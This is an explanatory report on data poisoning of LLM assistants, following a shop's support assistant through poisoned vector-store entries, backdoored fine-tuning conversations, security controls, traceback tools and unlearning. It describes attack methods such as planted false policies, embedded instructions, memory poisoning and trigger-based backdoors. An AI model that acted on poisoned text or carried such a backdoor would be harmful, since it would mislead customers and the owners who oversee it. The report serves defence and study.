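The anonymous blog post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026) describes a set of coding examples, 1,000 clean and 50 with a backdoor, that its author uploaded to Hugging Face. The author says the set stayed up for six months. If the account is true, it would be the closest case on public record to third-party fine-tuning poisoning.

The post lists monthly download figures from October 2025 to March 2026 that total 2,400. The author reports telling Hugging Face about the dataset in April and says the platform removed it within 48 hours without warning the people who had downloaded it. No independent confirmation is known. The original page is gone, and the caption of the post's picture describes it as an AI-generated mock-up.

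The account is technically plausible. Fifty poisoned examples among 1,050 is within the range where backdoors began to work in controlled experiments. But *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* acknowledges that its author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data or whether the backdoor ever activated. The author put a distinctive name in the poisoned examples so that it might turn up in the output of a model trained on them, but reports no case of this.

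The post is also wrong to treat the 2,400 downloads as 2,400 people, because a training script can download the same dataset every time it runs, and other programs collect datasets in bulk. At best, the story shows that a platform hosted poisoned examples for half a year and that some people or programs downloaded them.

### Campaigns against training data

Some people openly try to poison training data as a protest. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers text with deliberate errors. No public test appears to show that the project has changed a released model.

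Even if the campaign had an effect, it would be hard to demonstrate. A model trained on the poisoned text might make mistakes in its code, but models trained on ordinary text also make mistakes. Linking the mistakes to the campaign would require comparing the model with one trained on the same data without the poison, and only the developer could build that second model. A rare, recognisable behaviour would be easier to trace to a campaign than general errors.

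Outsiders have even less to examine when a company fine-tunes a model on private data. They can't see the examples, and customers see only a few of the model's answers. If the shop discovered the contractor's 60 conversations, it would still have to work out whether the contractor had sabotaged the data or misread the returns policy. If it decided the contractor had misread the policy, it would correct the data and have no incident to report.

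## Which standard security controls apply, and where do they fall short?

Most of the controls that could keep a false returns policy out of the shop's vector store, or the contractor's 60 conversations out of its fine-tuning set, are older than language models. They include the logins, approvals and logs that companies already use to protect payroll and customer records. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, part of its online AI Exchange guide, argues that the controls for training data also apply to a retrieval store, because the owner uses both to control how the model behaves. That seems right, and a company that thinks of its store as just a search index will probably protect it too little. But most of these controls govern who can change the data, and few check whether the data is true.

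### Logins, permissions and separate stores

Authentication means verifying the identity of the person or program making a change. A vector store needs at least a login for every write, which the exposed Chroma databases lacked. Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires. NIST's (2026) draft outline of controls for predictive AI (models that produce forecasts or scores) applies this to programs as well as people. Training pipelines and monitoring tools should each have their own identity, and service accounts should have access only to specific datasets.

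The shop's assistant needs to read the returns policy but not edit it. The program that copies the jacket maker's pages every night needs to write only to a collection of product pages. If each has only the access it needs, someone who breaks into the jacket maker's website can't overwrite the policy, but they can still add a false paragraph about returns to a product page. Unless the shop restricts searches for refund questions to its own policy documents, the retriever will rank that paragraph alongside the real policy.

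For fine-tuning data, OWASP suggests dividing the development environment into areas, so that an engineer who needs to read the training data can't necessarily change it. The shop could let the contractor add conversations but not delete any. That would stop the contractor from removing genuine conversations about the jacket brand, but not from adding the 60 false ones, because the contractor's job requires permission to add conversations.

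Separation matters most when several customers share a system. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) recommends permission checks on vector stores and strict partitions between groups of users. If a software company runs assistants for many shops and gives each shop its own partition, a false policy in one shop's store can't reach another shop's customers. Separate memories would also hinder attacks like MINJA, which rely on users sharing a memory. Partitions don't help if the company copies the same poisoned supplier page into all of them.

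A model's weights have no such partitions. If the software company trains one model on conversations from every shop, poisoned examples from one shop can change the model's answers for all the shops. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the training sets apart and train a separate adapter for each shop.

### Review before a change takes effect

Requiring a second person to approve each change is one of the few standard controls that can catch false content. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the data and settings that shape an agent's behaviour. The shop's returns policy might change once a year, so a manager could easily check every edit. But nobody could check every change to thousands of product pages that software copies overnight, or every note that an agent saves during a task.

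Reviewers of a fine-tuning set usually have to read a sample. If a reviewer reads a random 200 of the shop's 5,000 conversations, each poisoned one has a 4% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 60 is about

1 − 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 91%

In a set of 100,000 conversations, a sample of 200 is 0.2%, and the chance that it includes at least one of 60 poisoned examples falls to 1 − 0.998⁶⁰, or about 11%. An attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples in a large set as in a small one, so the reviewer must still read 4% of the set to have the same chance of finding one. In the larger set, that is 4,000 conversations, or about 67 hours at a minute each.

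The reviewer also has to recognise a false conversation, which is easy if they can check it against the returns policy. But some poisoned data contains nothing a reviewer could recognise as harmful, such as the number sequences that passed on misalignment in experiments by Cloud and colleagues.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, relies heavily on cryptography, including hashes and signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A person signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed that exact file.

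The agencies recommend signing the original data, having each person sign the revisions they make, and recording changes in an append-only ledger. The owner should also check the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the owner should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Hashing suits a fine-tuning set well. The shop can hash the set when a manager approves it and compare the hash just before training, which would expose any change in between. Hashes also protect datasets that consist of links. OWASP gives the example of LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses of images instead of containing them. Anyone who buys an expired address on such a list can change what later users download. According to NSA, about $1,000 often buys enough addresses to poison such a dataset, and for one dataset $60 was enough. If the curator published a hash of each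 item, users could detect and discard any swapped item.

A vector store is harder to protect because the retriever searches embeddings of chunks, not the signed document. Someone with access to the database could rewrite a chunk, or change only its embedding so that questions about refunds no longer retrieve it. The shop therefore also needs hashes of the chunks and embeddings, and must recalculate them whenever it replaces the embedding model.

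None of this catches data that was already false when somebody first signed it. OWASP also warns that false or incomplete provenance claims weaken the whole approach. It notes that an AI bill of materials, a structured list of a system's models, datasets and components, blocks nothing until an organisation builds a check that reads it.

### Logs, suppliers and tests

OWASP recommends monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests recording the model's full inputs and outputs as well. He expects attackers to refine their methods by trial and error, so failed attempts to use a tool may be an early warning.

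Logs won't always provide that warning. The simulated attacker in the PoisonedRAG experiments never queried the system, and the contractor's 60 conversations would be logged as ordinary work during normal hours. Logs are more useful after someone discovers poisoned data, provided they record which stored entries each answer used and which version of the training set was used for each model.

NSA also suggests using the speed of a performance change to tell an attack from data drift, in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. A slow decline probably means drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to mean an attack. This test works poorly for backdoors, which rarely affect overall performance.

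OWASP recommends checking an outside data or model supplier's reputation, security testing and access controls, and whether it promises to report incidents. NSA advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certificate a good deal, because a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

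For the vector store, vetting would help the shop avoid a jacket maker with a badly protected website, but it wouldn't stop one with a secure website from writing flattering pages about its own jackets. For fine-tuning, the checks should cover the base model and any adapters as well as purchased examples. A valid signature on an adapter confirms that the shop has the file the publisher released, but that file may contain a backdoor the publisher put there. A contract may entitle the shop to compensation for the backdoor but doesn't remove it.

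**Testing before release.** NSA calls for fresh validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The shop could do the same for its vector store by writing 200 questions with known answers, covering the refund period for every brand it sells, and running them on a copy before the night's changes go live. This would catch a false 7-day policy if the retriever returned it for those questions. The questions would also expose the contractor's backdoor, because they happen to include its trigger.

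These tests would still miss a trigger unrelated to brands, and OWASP acknowledges this limitation of regular testing. Test results also go out of date almost immediately for an agent that saves new memories all day.

### Limits on what the assistant can do

Since some poison will get past all these controls, the owner can also limit the damage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 OWASP list advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and to give agents as few tools, functions and permissions as possible.

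David C cites a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a person's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. The shop's assistant always processes the customer's message, so it could look up that customer's order or request a refund, but not approve one. While reading a supplier's page, it could do only what the supplier could. For an agent with a memory, the rule would mean that a stranger's email can't create a permanent record, since the stranger has no right to edit the user's notes.

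These limits work equally well against a poisoned store and a poisoned model, because ordinary software outside the model enforces them. If the payment system sends refunds only to the card the customer paid with, neither an embedded instruction nor a backdoor can redirect the money. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Limits on actions protect much less against false statements. Invicti quotes the 2026 list's advice to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model. But a support assistant's answers are themselves important, and it needs no special permission to tell a customer that the refund limit is 7 days. The shop could also limit answers, for example by having software insert the refund period from a field that only two managers can edit. That is practical for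 a few critical facts but not for everything customers ask.

A false statement can also lead an agent to take an action that the rules allow. In experiments by Torres and colleagues, agents sent email to a false address they had saved. A narrower limit would be useful in that case, such as asking the user to confirm any new address before its first use.

### Why a filter can't separate data from instructions

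Database software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to a database, and careless programs used to paste a visitor's text straight into an instruction. A visitor could then type text that the database ran as a command. The reliable solution is a parameterised query, such as

`SELECT refund_days FROM policies WHERE brand = ?`

The database first reads this line as the complete instruction. It then receives the customer's text separately, as the value for the question mark. Whatever the customer types, the database only compares it with the brand names in the table.

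Parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection in programs that use them by keeping data separate from the command. A language model has no separate place for the customer's text or the retrieved passages, so David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, or train models to give priority to the owner's instructions. Both make an attack harder, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways.

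NIST's draft outline is more optimistic, and recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for one of its two examples, a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings, because a temperature reading shouldn't contain a command. The other example is a system that screens job applicants' résumés, and David C uses hidden text in a résumé to illustrate prompt injection. If a language model reads the résumés, a filter can reject computer commands but can't reliably recognise an ordinary sentence addressed to the model.

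Many filters also check the wrong text. Schneider points out in *RAG security* that developers treat the user's question as untrusted but implicitly trust the retrieved passages, although both end up in the same prompt. If the shop filters only customers' messages, it will never check the poisoned entry. Even a filter that checked all text for instructions would let through a false statement that contains none, such as the 7-day policy.

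### Authentic but false

Suppose someone signs a returns policy with a 7-day limit and nobody changes it afterwards. The policy is authentic and intact, but it is still false. A signature check amounts to

valid = Verify(public key, text, signature)

The shop's real refund period isn't one of the inputs, so it can't affect the result. Hashes, ledgers and logs have the same limit. They help the owner check who wrote something and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is true or harmless.

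NSA acknowledges that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, help people judge authenticity but don't settle whether the content is true. Yet in the same document, NSA adopts a definition of data integrity that starts with how far people can trust data because of its provenance. A manager who reads that a vector store has "passed its integrity checks" could easily conclude that its contents are correct.

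Provenance is some evidence of truth, but how much depends on the subject. If the manager who sets the refund period signs a policy saying it is 30 days, the policy is almost certainly right, because that manager decides the period. The same manager's signature on a page saying a jacket is waterproof is much weaker evidence. Integrity controls therefore protect statements of a company's own rules better than statements about the outside world.

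Three cases show the difference. In the first, a thief uses a stolen staff account to change 30 days to 7 in the policy. In the second, the contractor writes false conversations under their own name. In the third, the shop's software automatically indexes a public page that contains a false refund rule.

| Control | Stolen staff account | Malicious contractor | Public page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Helps if it needs more than a stolen password | No help | No help, since the author never logs in |
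| Least privilege | Limits which documents the thief can edit | Limits the contractor to adding conversations | Limits which collection the page enters |
| Second person's approval | Can stop the change | Can stop the conversations | Impractical for many pages |
| Hash | Matches the false version | Matches the false version | Matches the false version |
| Signature | Helps if the thief can't use the employee's key | Valid | Usually absent |
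| Provenance record | Names the wrong person | Names the right person | Names the website |
| Log | May show an unusual time or place | Shows normal work | Shows a routine copy |

If a thief steals an employee's account and the editing software automatically signs changes for anyone logged in, the thief's changes get valid signatures and the ledger permanently records them under the employee's name. Keeping the signing key on a separate device that the employee has to touch would prevent this. Requiring approval from a second account also helps, because the thief would have to steal both accounts or deceive the approver.

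**The contractor.** The records correctly show that the contractor wrote the conversations from a genuine account and that nobody has altered them. NSA tells owners to protect data against insiders from the moment it enters their systems, but these conversations were already false when they arrived. OWASP recommends screening development staff, which may exclude some people with a history of fraud. A contractor who knows that each conversation carries their name may be less willing to lie. If they lie anyway, someone has to compare the conversations with the policy to stop them.

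NSA acknowledges that data crawled from the web has no trusted curator to notice malicious edits and no original version to hash. The shop can sign an accurate record of when its crawler copied the public page, but that record doesn't show whether the refund rule on the page is correct.

The NSA recommends accepting crawled information only when many sites agree on it, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. An organisation that can't check such data properly shouldn't use it for now. Agreement is good evidence for the date of a moon landing but much weaker evidence for a jacket's washing instructions, because shops probably copied those from the maker, and one false page could produce ten matching ones.

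The shop could also wait before it indexes a change. The NSA recommends that collectors of crowd-sourced pages randomise the order of their snapshots or freeze edits long enough for a review, so that attackers have to keep control of a page for longer. If the shop indexed only text that had stayed unchanged for a week, the page's owner would have time to undo vandalism. Waiting doesn't help if the owner wrote the false rule, and it also delays genuine corrections by a week.

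### The source often needs more protection than the database

Suppose only one service account can write to the shop's vector store, and its job is to copy policy documents from a shared folder every night. If 40 employees can edit that folder, all 40 can in effect write to the store. Suppose also that each account has a 1% chance of theft per year and that thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the employees' accounts is

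1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The chance that the service account's credentials are stolen is 1%. The rates in this example are invented, and thefts are rarely independent, but the example shows why stronger protection for the database would achieve little here. Cutting the number of people who can edit the returns policy from 40 to two would lower the risk to that document to about 2%.

Comparing the store with the folder wouldn't reveal the problem either, because their contents would be identical and all the hashes would match. If an employee deleted the false policy only from the store, the nightly job would copy it back.

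Fine-tuning data also comes from upstream sources, such as the support system where staff write to customers and the button customers use to rate answers. OWASP describes attackers who use fake accounts to post positive product reviews, which later enter a training set and cause a model to recommend those products more often. NSA says user feedback needs the same protection as training data. The shop might therefore accept ratings only from customers with a real order and limit how many each can submit. Checking the security settings of the training set's database would not show whether either measure is in place.

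The database still needs protection, but an organization with a small budget should probably start by listing every person, website and program whose text ends up in the vector store or the training set.

### What the main guidance recommends

The guidance in the following table is not binding on private companies such as the shop. The status of the NIST documents comes from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) and the page that replaced it, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

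| Guidance | Status | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning | Current edition, August 2026 | Covers poisoned training data and now also subverted fine-tuning |
| OWASP LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Current edition, August 2026 | Covers the vector store, with the same scope as in 2025 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Online guide | Applies training-data controls to retrieval data |
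| NIST AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025 | Names and classifies attacks and countermeasures |
| NIST control overlays | Outline for predictive AI only, January 2026 | Will adapt general security controls to AI |
| *AI Data Security*, from US and allied agencies | Published May 2025 | Covers signatures, provenance and supplier certificates |
| MITRE ATLAS | Online catalogue | Lists attackers' techniques, including AML.T0020, Poison Training Data |

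An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, with advice on applying them to one kind of system. NIST is building the AI overlays by matching each attack in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls. It planned to publish a full draft for predictive AI by the end of June 2026, but by October 20 its project page still listed nothing later than the January outline. The volume on adapting and using generative AI, which would cover the shop's assistant, had no public draft.

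The October update changed only the project's name. An executive order had required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so anyone searching for the overlays now needs to use the new title.

The guidance also classifies poisoning in ways that can be confusing. NIST puts a tampered RAG store under prompt injection. The OWASP list splits the shop's problems between three entries: the false policy fits LLM09, the contractor's conversations fit LLM05, and an instruction planted in the store belongs partly under LLM01, prompt injection.

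OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), the predecessor of LLM05, sensibly recommends tracking where data comes from, keeping versions of datasets and running simulated attacks. It also recommends watching the training loss, but this would reveal very little about 60 false conversations. Finally, it recommends using RAG to reduce false answers, but a company that added RAG without protecting the vector store would give attackers a second place to insert poisoned data.

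Binding rules apply more narrowly. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to their information systems, but NIST describes the AI overlays as suggestions that other organisations can borrow as they see fit. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but a shop's support assistant would not normally be high-risk. The shop is most likely to be bound by its own contracts, for instance if a business customer requires it to follow the OWASP list.

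### Where the evidence is missing

These documents report no experiments in which a login rule, an approval step or a signature reduced the number of successful poisonings. That hardly matters for some controls, such as login rules, which clearly make it harder for strangers to write to a database. Evidence would be much more useful for supplier certificates and human review, because their success depends on how people behave.

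The earlier calculation assumed that the reviewer would recognize every poisoned conversation in the sample. If the reviewer noticed only half of them, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 91% to 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. A company could measure its own reviewers' recognition rate by planting known false examples and counting how many they find. NSA says it is still impractical to prescribe precise methods for automatically filtering the data behind large general-purpose models.

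Some numbers in the guidance come from systems very different from deployed language models. OWASP describes selective amnesia, a method that makes a model forget both its task and its backdoor, then teaches it the task again. The method reportedly needs clean data equal to only 0.1% of the original training set and runs about 30 times faster than training from scratch. But the speed comparison uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence of the speedup for a model that writes answers to customers.

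If only a few training examples are poisoned, NSA and OWASP both recommend adding clean data to outnumber them, but in newer tests by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data hardly weakened fine-tuning attacks.

Splitting the data looks more promising. OWASP suggests dividing the training set at random, training a separate model on each part and ignoring any model whose answer differs from the rest. With five parts, each model would train on about 12 of the contractor's 60 conversations. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama gives an attack success rate of 86% for 60 poisoned examples in 5,000, but about 28% for 12 in 1,000. The formula describes a different kind of backdoor, so the 28% is only a rough guide. A contractor who planted 300 conversations would cancel the benefit. The shop would also have to run five models for every question and decide when two differently worded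 answers agree.

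## How is poisoned data traced and removed?

Suppose the controls fail, and a customer complains that the shop's assistant refused a refund after three weeks, although the real policy allows 30 days. The shop has to find the text behind that answer and remove every copy. This is easier when the text is in the vector store, because the model received it as readable passages. If none of the passages it received mentions a 7-day limit, the cause is more likely in the model's weights, or the answer may be an ordinary mistake.

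### From a wrong answer back to an entry

To check the passages, the shop needs records saved when the system answered. In *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), the system saves the ranked list of retrieved chunks with their identifiers, the exact passages that went into the prompt, the complete prompt and the answer. If the shop saved only the question and answer, it could run the search again, but the nightly copying job may have changed the store since then. The shop also needs a provenance record to trace the chunk to its source document and the person who edited that document.

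*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a system that automates the search for the poisoned entry. It starts from the question and the reported wrong answer, retrieves the top five texts, and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards that answer. It removes those that do, retrieves again, and repeats until it has found five texts that don't. The researchers tested it with three attacks on three sets of questions, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

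The same loop helps distinguish poisoning from an ordinary error. If the system still gives the same wrong answer after the removals, the stored texts probably weren't the cause.

RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested it on four such attacks with two sets of questions, and it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts. Instructions in those texts misled the language model judging them.

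Their replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in batches of five. It stops once half of the batches tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if the first two batches reproduce it and the next two don't, the search ends after 20 texts. The search therefore also covers planted texts that had ranked just too low to reach the model but could do so once the higher-ranked ones are deleted.

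Each text then gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how predictable it makes the question's wording, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. After putting the scores on a common scale, the software averages them:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence on the answer) / 3

It splits the texts into two groups by this average and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. The tests covered nine attacks, with 100 wrong answers for each. On the two sets of questions above, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of the texts correctly and missed almost none of the planted ones. Deleting the texts it flagged cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Each search took about two seconds, but the machine had eight powerful graphics chips.

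Splitting texts into two groups always produces a "poisoned" group, even if nobody has poisoned anything. Neither method checks whether a text is false. If a customer reported a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics would flag the shop's real returns policy, because the policy supports that answer. Both papers assume that the reported answers are wrong, so an employee should compare each flagged text with the written policy before deleting it.

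Deleting a whole chunk can also remove a lot of good text. With OpenAI's default settings, a chunk contains 800 tokens, and the false refund period may take up only one sentence. Cui and Liu's system replays the saved prompt with one passage hidden at a time and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most. It then does the same with that passage's sentences and phrases. It doesn't run a new search because a search on edited text might return different passages, making it unclear what had changed the answer.

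On Natural Questions, between 0.3% and 13% of the characters this system marked were harmless, depending on the attack. For methods that mark whole passages, over 90% were harmless. But the system can trace an answer only if the answer matches a claim in a retrieved passage. On MS-MARCO, up to 48% of one model's answers under attack matched no planted claim.

These methods are all used only after somebody notices a wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TRACE, which runs before the model answers. It calculates which words in each retrieved passage most affect the model's output, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. The calculation requires access to the model's weights. At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised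 false alarms on 13% of clean ones.

If ten of the shop's 10,000 daily questions retrieved poisoned texts, TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. The paper therefore recommends it only as a first screen. TRACE isn't designed to catch a single planted text, and it can flag genuine passages because they agree with each other. When at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, although that test used only 17 questions. Stating the refund period on six pages makes the shop's answer harder to poison, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

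### Removing every copy

Researchers have studied how to attack a store much more than how to clean one up. Of the 56 defence studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only four focus mainly on the stored knowledge itself, including its provenance and repair.

Deleting a false document at its source may not change what the model reads. *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), an August blog post (Eric, 2026), demonstrated this with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed 30 days. An outside editor published a version that allowed 180, and the software copied it into the searchable collection without a review. When the owner withdrew the false version, the register of sources correctly listed the 30-day policy as valid again, but the collection still contained the 180-day one. All five test queries retrieved the false version before the owner rebuilt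 the collection, and none did afterward.

The experiment consisted of only 20 runs with one policy and one small model, and it used a simple word-matching search instead of a vector store. That search returns the same text every time, so the five queries amount to little more than one observation. The experiment shows how a withdrawn policy can stay in use, but not how often this happens in real systems. Eric points out that a failed rebuild or a blocked queue can also leave an old version in place, even without an attacker.

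In a larger system, the 180-day policy could survive in several places.

| Where it remains | Why deleting the document isn't enough | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | The software made them before the deletion, often two for one paragraph | Rebuild that part of the store |
| Cached answers | The system reuses saved answers to common questions | Clear the cache |
| An agent's memory | The agent saved the rule, then wrote later notes that repeat it | Delete the later notes as well |
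| Backups | Restoring one brings the policy back | Label affected backups and clean them before use |
| Saved chats | The shop may use them as fine-tuning examples | Keep them out of the training set |
| Messages to customers | The shop can't delete them | Send a correction |

The shop can build a clean store beside the old one and switch all searches over at once, so that no customer's question reaches a half-repaired store. If it keeps dated versions, it can instead restore one from before the poisoning, which is quicker but undoes every genuine change since then. If the false policy entered on March 3 and the shop noticed on June 1, restoring the March 2 version would lose three months of new prices and product pages that rebuilding from approved documents would keep.

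In both cases the shop should check the texts the new store returns as well as the assistant's answers, because the model may answer correctly from the real policy while the false one is still among the retrieved passages.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A fine-tuned model keeps no list of the examples behind an answer. Every example in the training set may have shifted weights that affect it. Influence functions estimate how much an answer would have changed if one example had been missing from training. The usual approximation is

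influence of example i ≈ g · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here g is the gradient for the bad answer, meaning how its loss changes with each weight, and gᵢ is the gradient for the training example. H is a matrix that describes how those gradients change as the weights change. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) applies this idea to poisoned data, but the attacks it covers target image data, so its results may not carry over to a language model. The contractor's 60 conversations would be difficult to trace because they all contain the same lie, so removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer. By the end of training, the model has also learned them well, which makes their gradients small. An owner who fine-tuned through an online service also doesn't have the weights needed for the calculation.

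The shop has simpler options. It can search the training set for every conversation that mentions 7 days. This would find a plainly stated lie, but not something like the number sequences that passed on misalignment. The shop can also retrain without some of the suspect data. Suppose the conversations came from eight contributors, one of whom is responsible. The shop trains a fresh model on the work of four and checks whether the false answer appears. Either result clears four people, so repeating the process twice more identifies the one responsible. The shop has to know what to test for, which it does once a customer has complained.

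### Going back, retraining or unlearning

Deleting the 60 conversations leaves the finished model unchanged, and the shop couldn't subtract their effect from the weights even if it had recorded every training step. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway to a target. A poisoned example with a target of 10 moves the weight to 5, and a clean example with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the poisoned step of 5 leaves −1.5, but training on only the clean example would have produced a weight of 1. The subtraction fails because the clean step depended on where the poisoned step had left the weight.

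The shop can go back to an earlier model, retrain, or try to make the model unlearn the examples. The times below are rough estimates for a small model and a few thousand examples.

| Remedy | Cost | Time | Certainty that the poison is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Storage, and the loss of later improvements | Minutes | High, if that version predates the poison |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Another training run, plus the cleaning | Hours to days | High only if the cleaning removes nearly all the poison |
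| Unlearning | A shorter training run, plus specialist testing | Hours to days | Low |

Rolling back is especially easy with an adapter, since the shop can load the previous one or run the original model without one. Retraining should start from the original model, because the poisoned one already contains the behaviour. The shop may also need a new provider for retraining, since OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning.

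Retraining is the usual standard for removing data, but *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that it fails if the owner has found only some of the poison, because the new model learns the trigger again from the rest. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama gives a rough estimate of how thoroughly a set of 5,000 conversations must be cleaned.

| Poisoned conversations removed | Left in the set | Predicted attack success rate |
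|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 | 78% |
| 40 | 20 | 57% |
| 50 | 10 | 13% |

Removing half the poison would therefore achieve very little. If the shop knows who wrote each conversation, it can remove everything the contractor supplied, including the conversations that look fine. This discards some good data but is much safer than trying to pick out only the false conversations.

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen examples without a full retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only if the result is close to what retraining would have produced:

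Dist(U, R) ≤ τ

U is the distribution of models that the unlearning method might produce, R is the distribution that retraining without the examples might produce, and τ is the largest difference between U and R that the owner will accept. The comparison uses distributions instead of single models because training involves chance.

Many methods described as unlearning only stop a model from giving a particular answer. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a reworded question or a little further training brought back what a model had supposedly forgotten. Quantization, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely to save memory, had the same effect. If the shop suppressed the 7-day answer this way, its next round of fine-tuning might restore it.

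According to *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), researchers have shown that leading unlearning methods fail to remove data poisoning. *Delta-Influence* describes further difficulties when the owner hasn't identified all the manipulated data, which could easily happen to the shop.

*DUP* (2025) reports better results. Its method looks for poisoned examples using the model's internal representations, then trains a small adapter to remove the backdoor while preserving normal performance. But an owner who can identify poisoned examples this reliably could also delete them and retrain, which takes little compute for 5,000 conversations. Unlearning would be more valuable for pretraining data, where retraining takes far more compute.

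### The order of work in an incident

An employee who deletes the false policy as soon as a complaint arrives may destroy the only record of who wrote it and when. The shop can protect customers just as quickly by hiding the entry from searches. A sensible order of work would be:

1. **Contain.** Hide the suspect entry, stop the nightly copying job and any planned training, and send refund questions to staff. If the model itself is suspect, switch to an earlier one.
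2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the store, caches, agent memories, logs, training set and model file, and record a hash of each copy.
3. **Trace.** Find the entry or examples, then find out how they got in. If a thief used a stolen staff account, check everything else that account changed.
4. **Rebuild.** Close the way in first, or the same person can poison the new store the following night.
5. **Retest.** Repeat the customer's original question, with different wordings and for other brands. Even if 100 tests produce no wrong answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.
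6. **Notify.** Tell affected customers, reopen the refunds that the assistant wrongly refused, and warn the supplier or platform that the poison came from. If an embedded instruction sent customers' details to an outsider, data-protection law may also set a deadline for reporting it.

The saved prompts make notification much easier after vector-store poisoning, because the shop can list every conversation in which the model received the false entry. If the model itself was poisoned, the prompts don't show which conversations were affected, so the shop would have to search all its past answers for the 7-day limit. If a customer's 30 days are about to run out, the shop should contact them as soon as it knows the answer was wrong, even before the whole process is finished.
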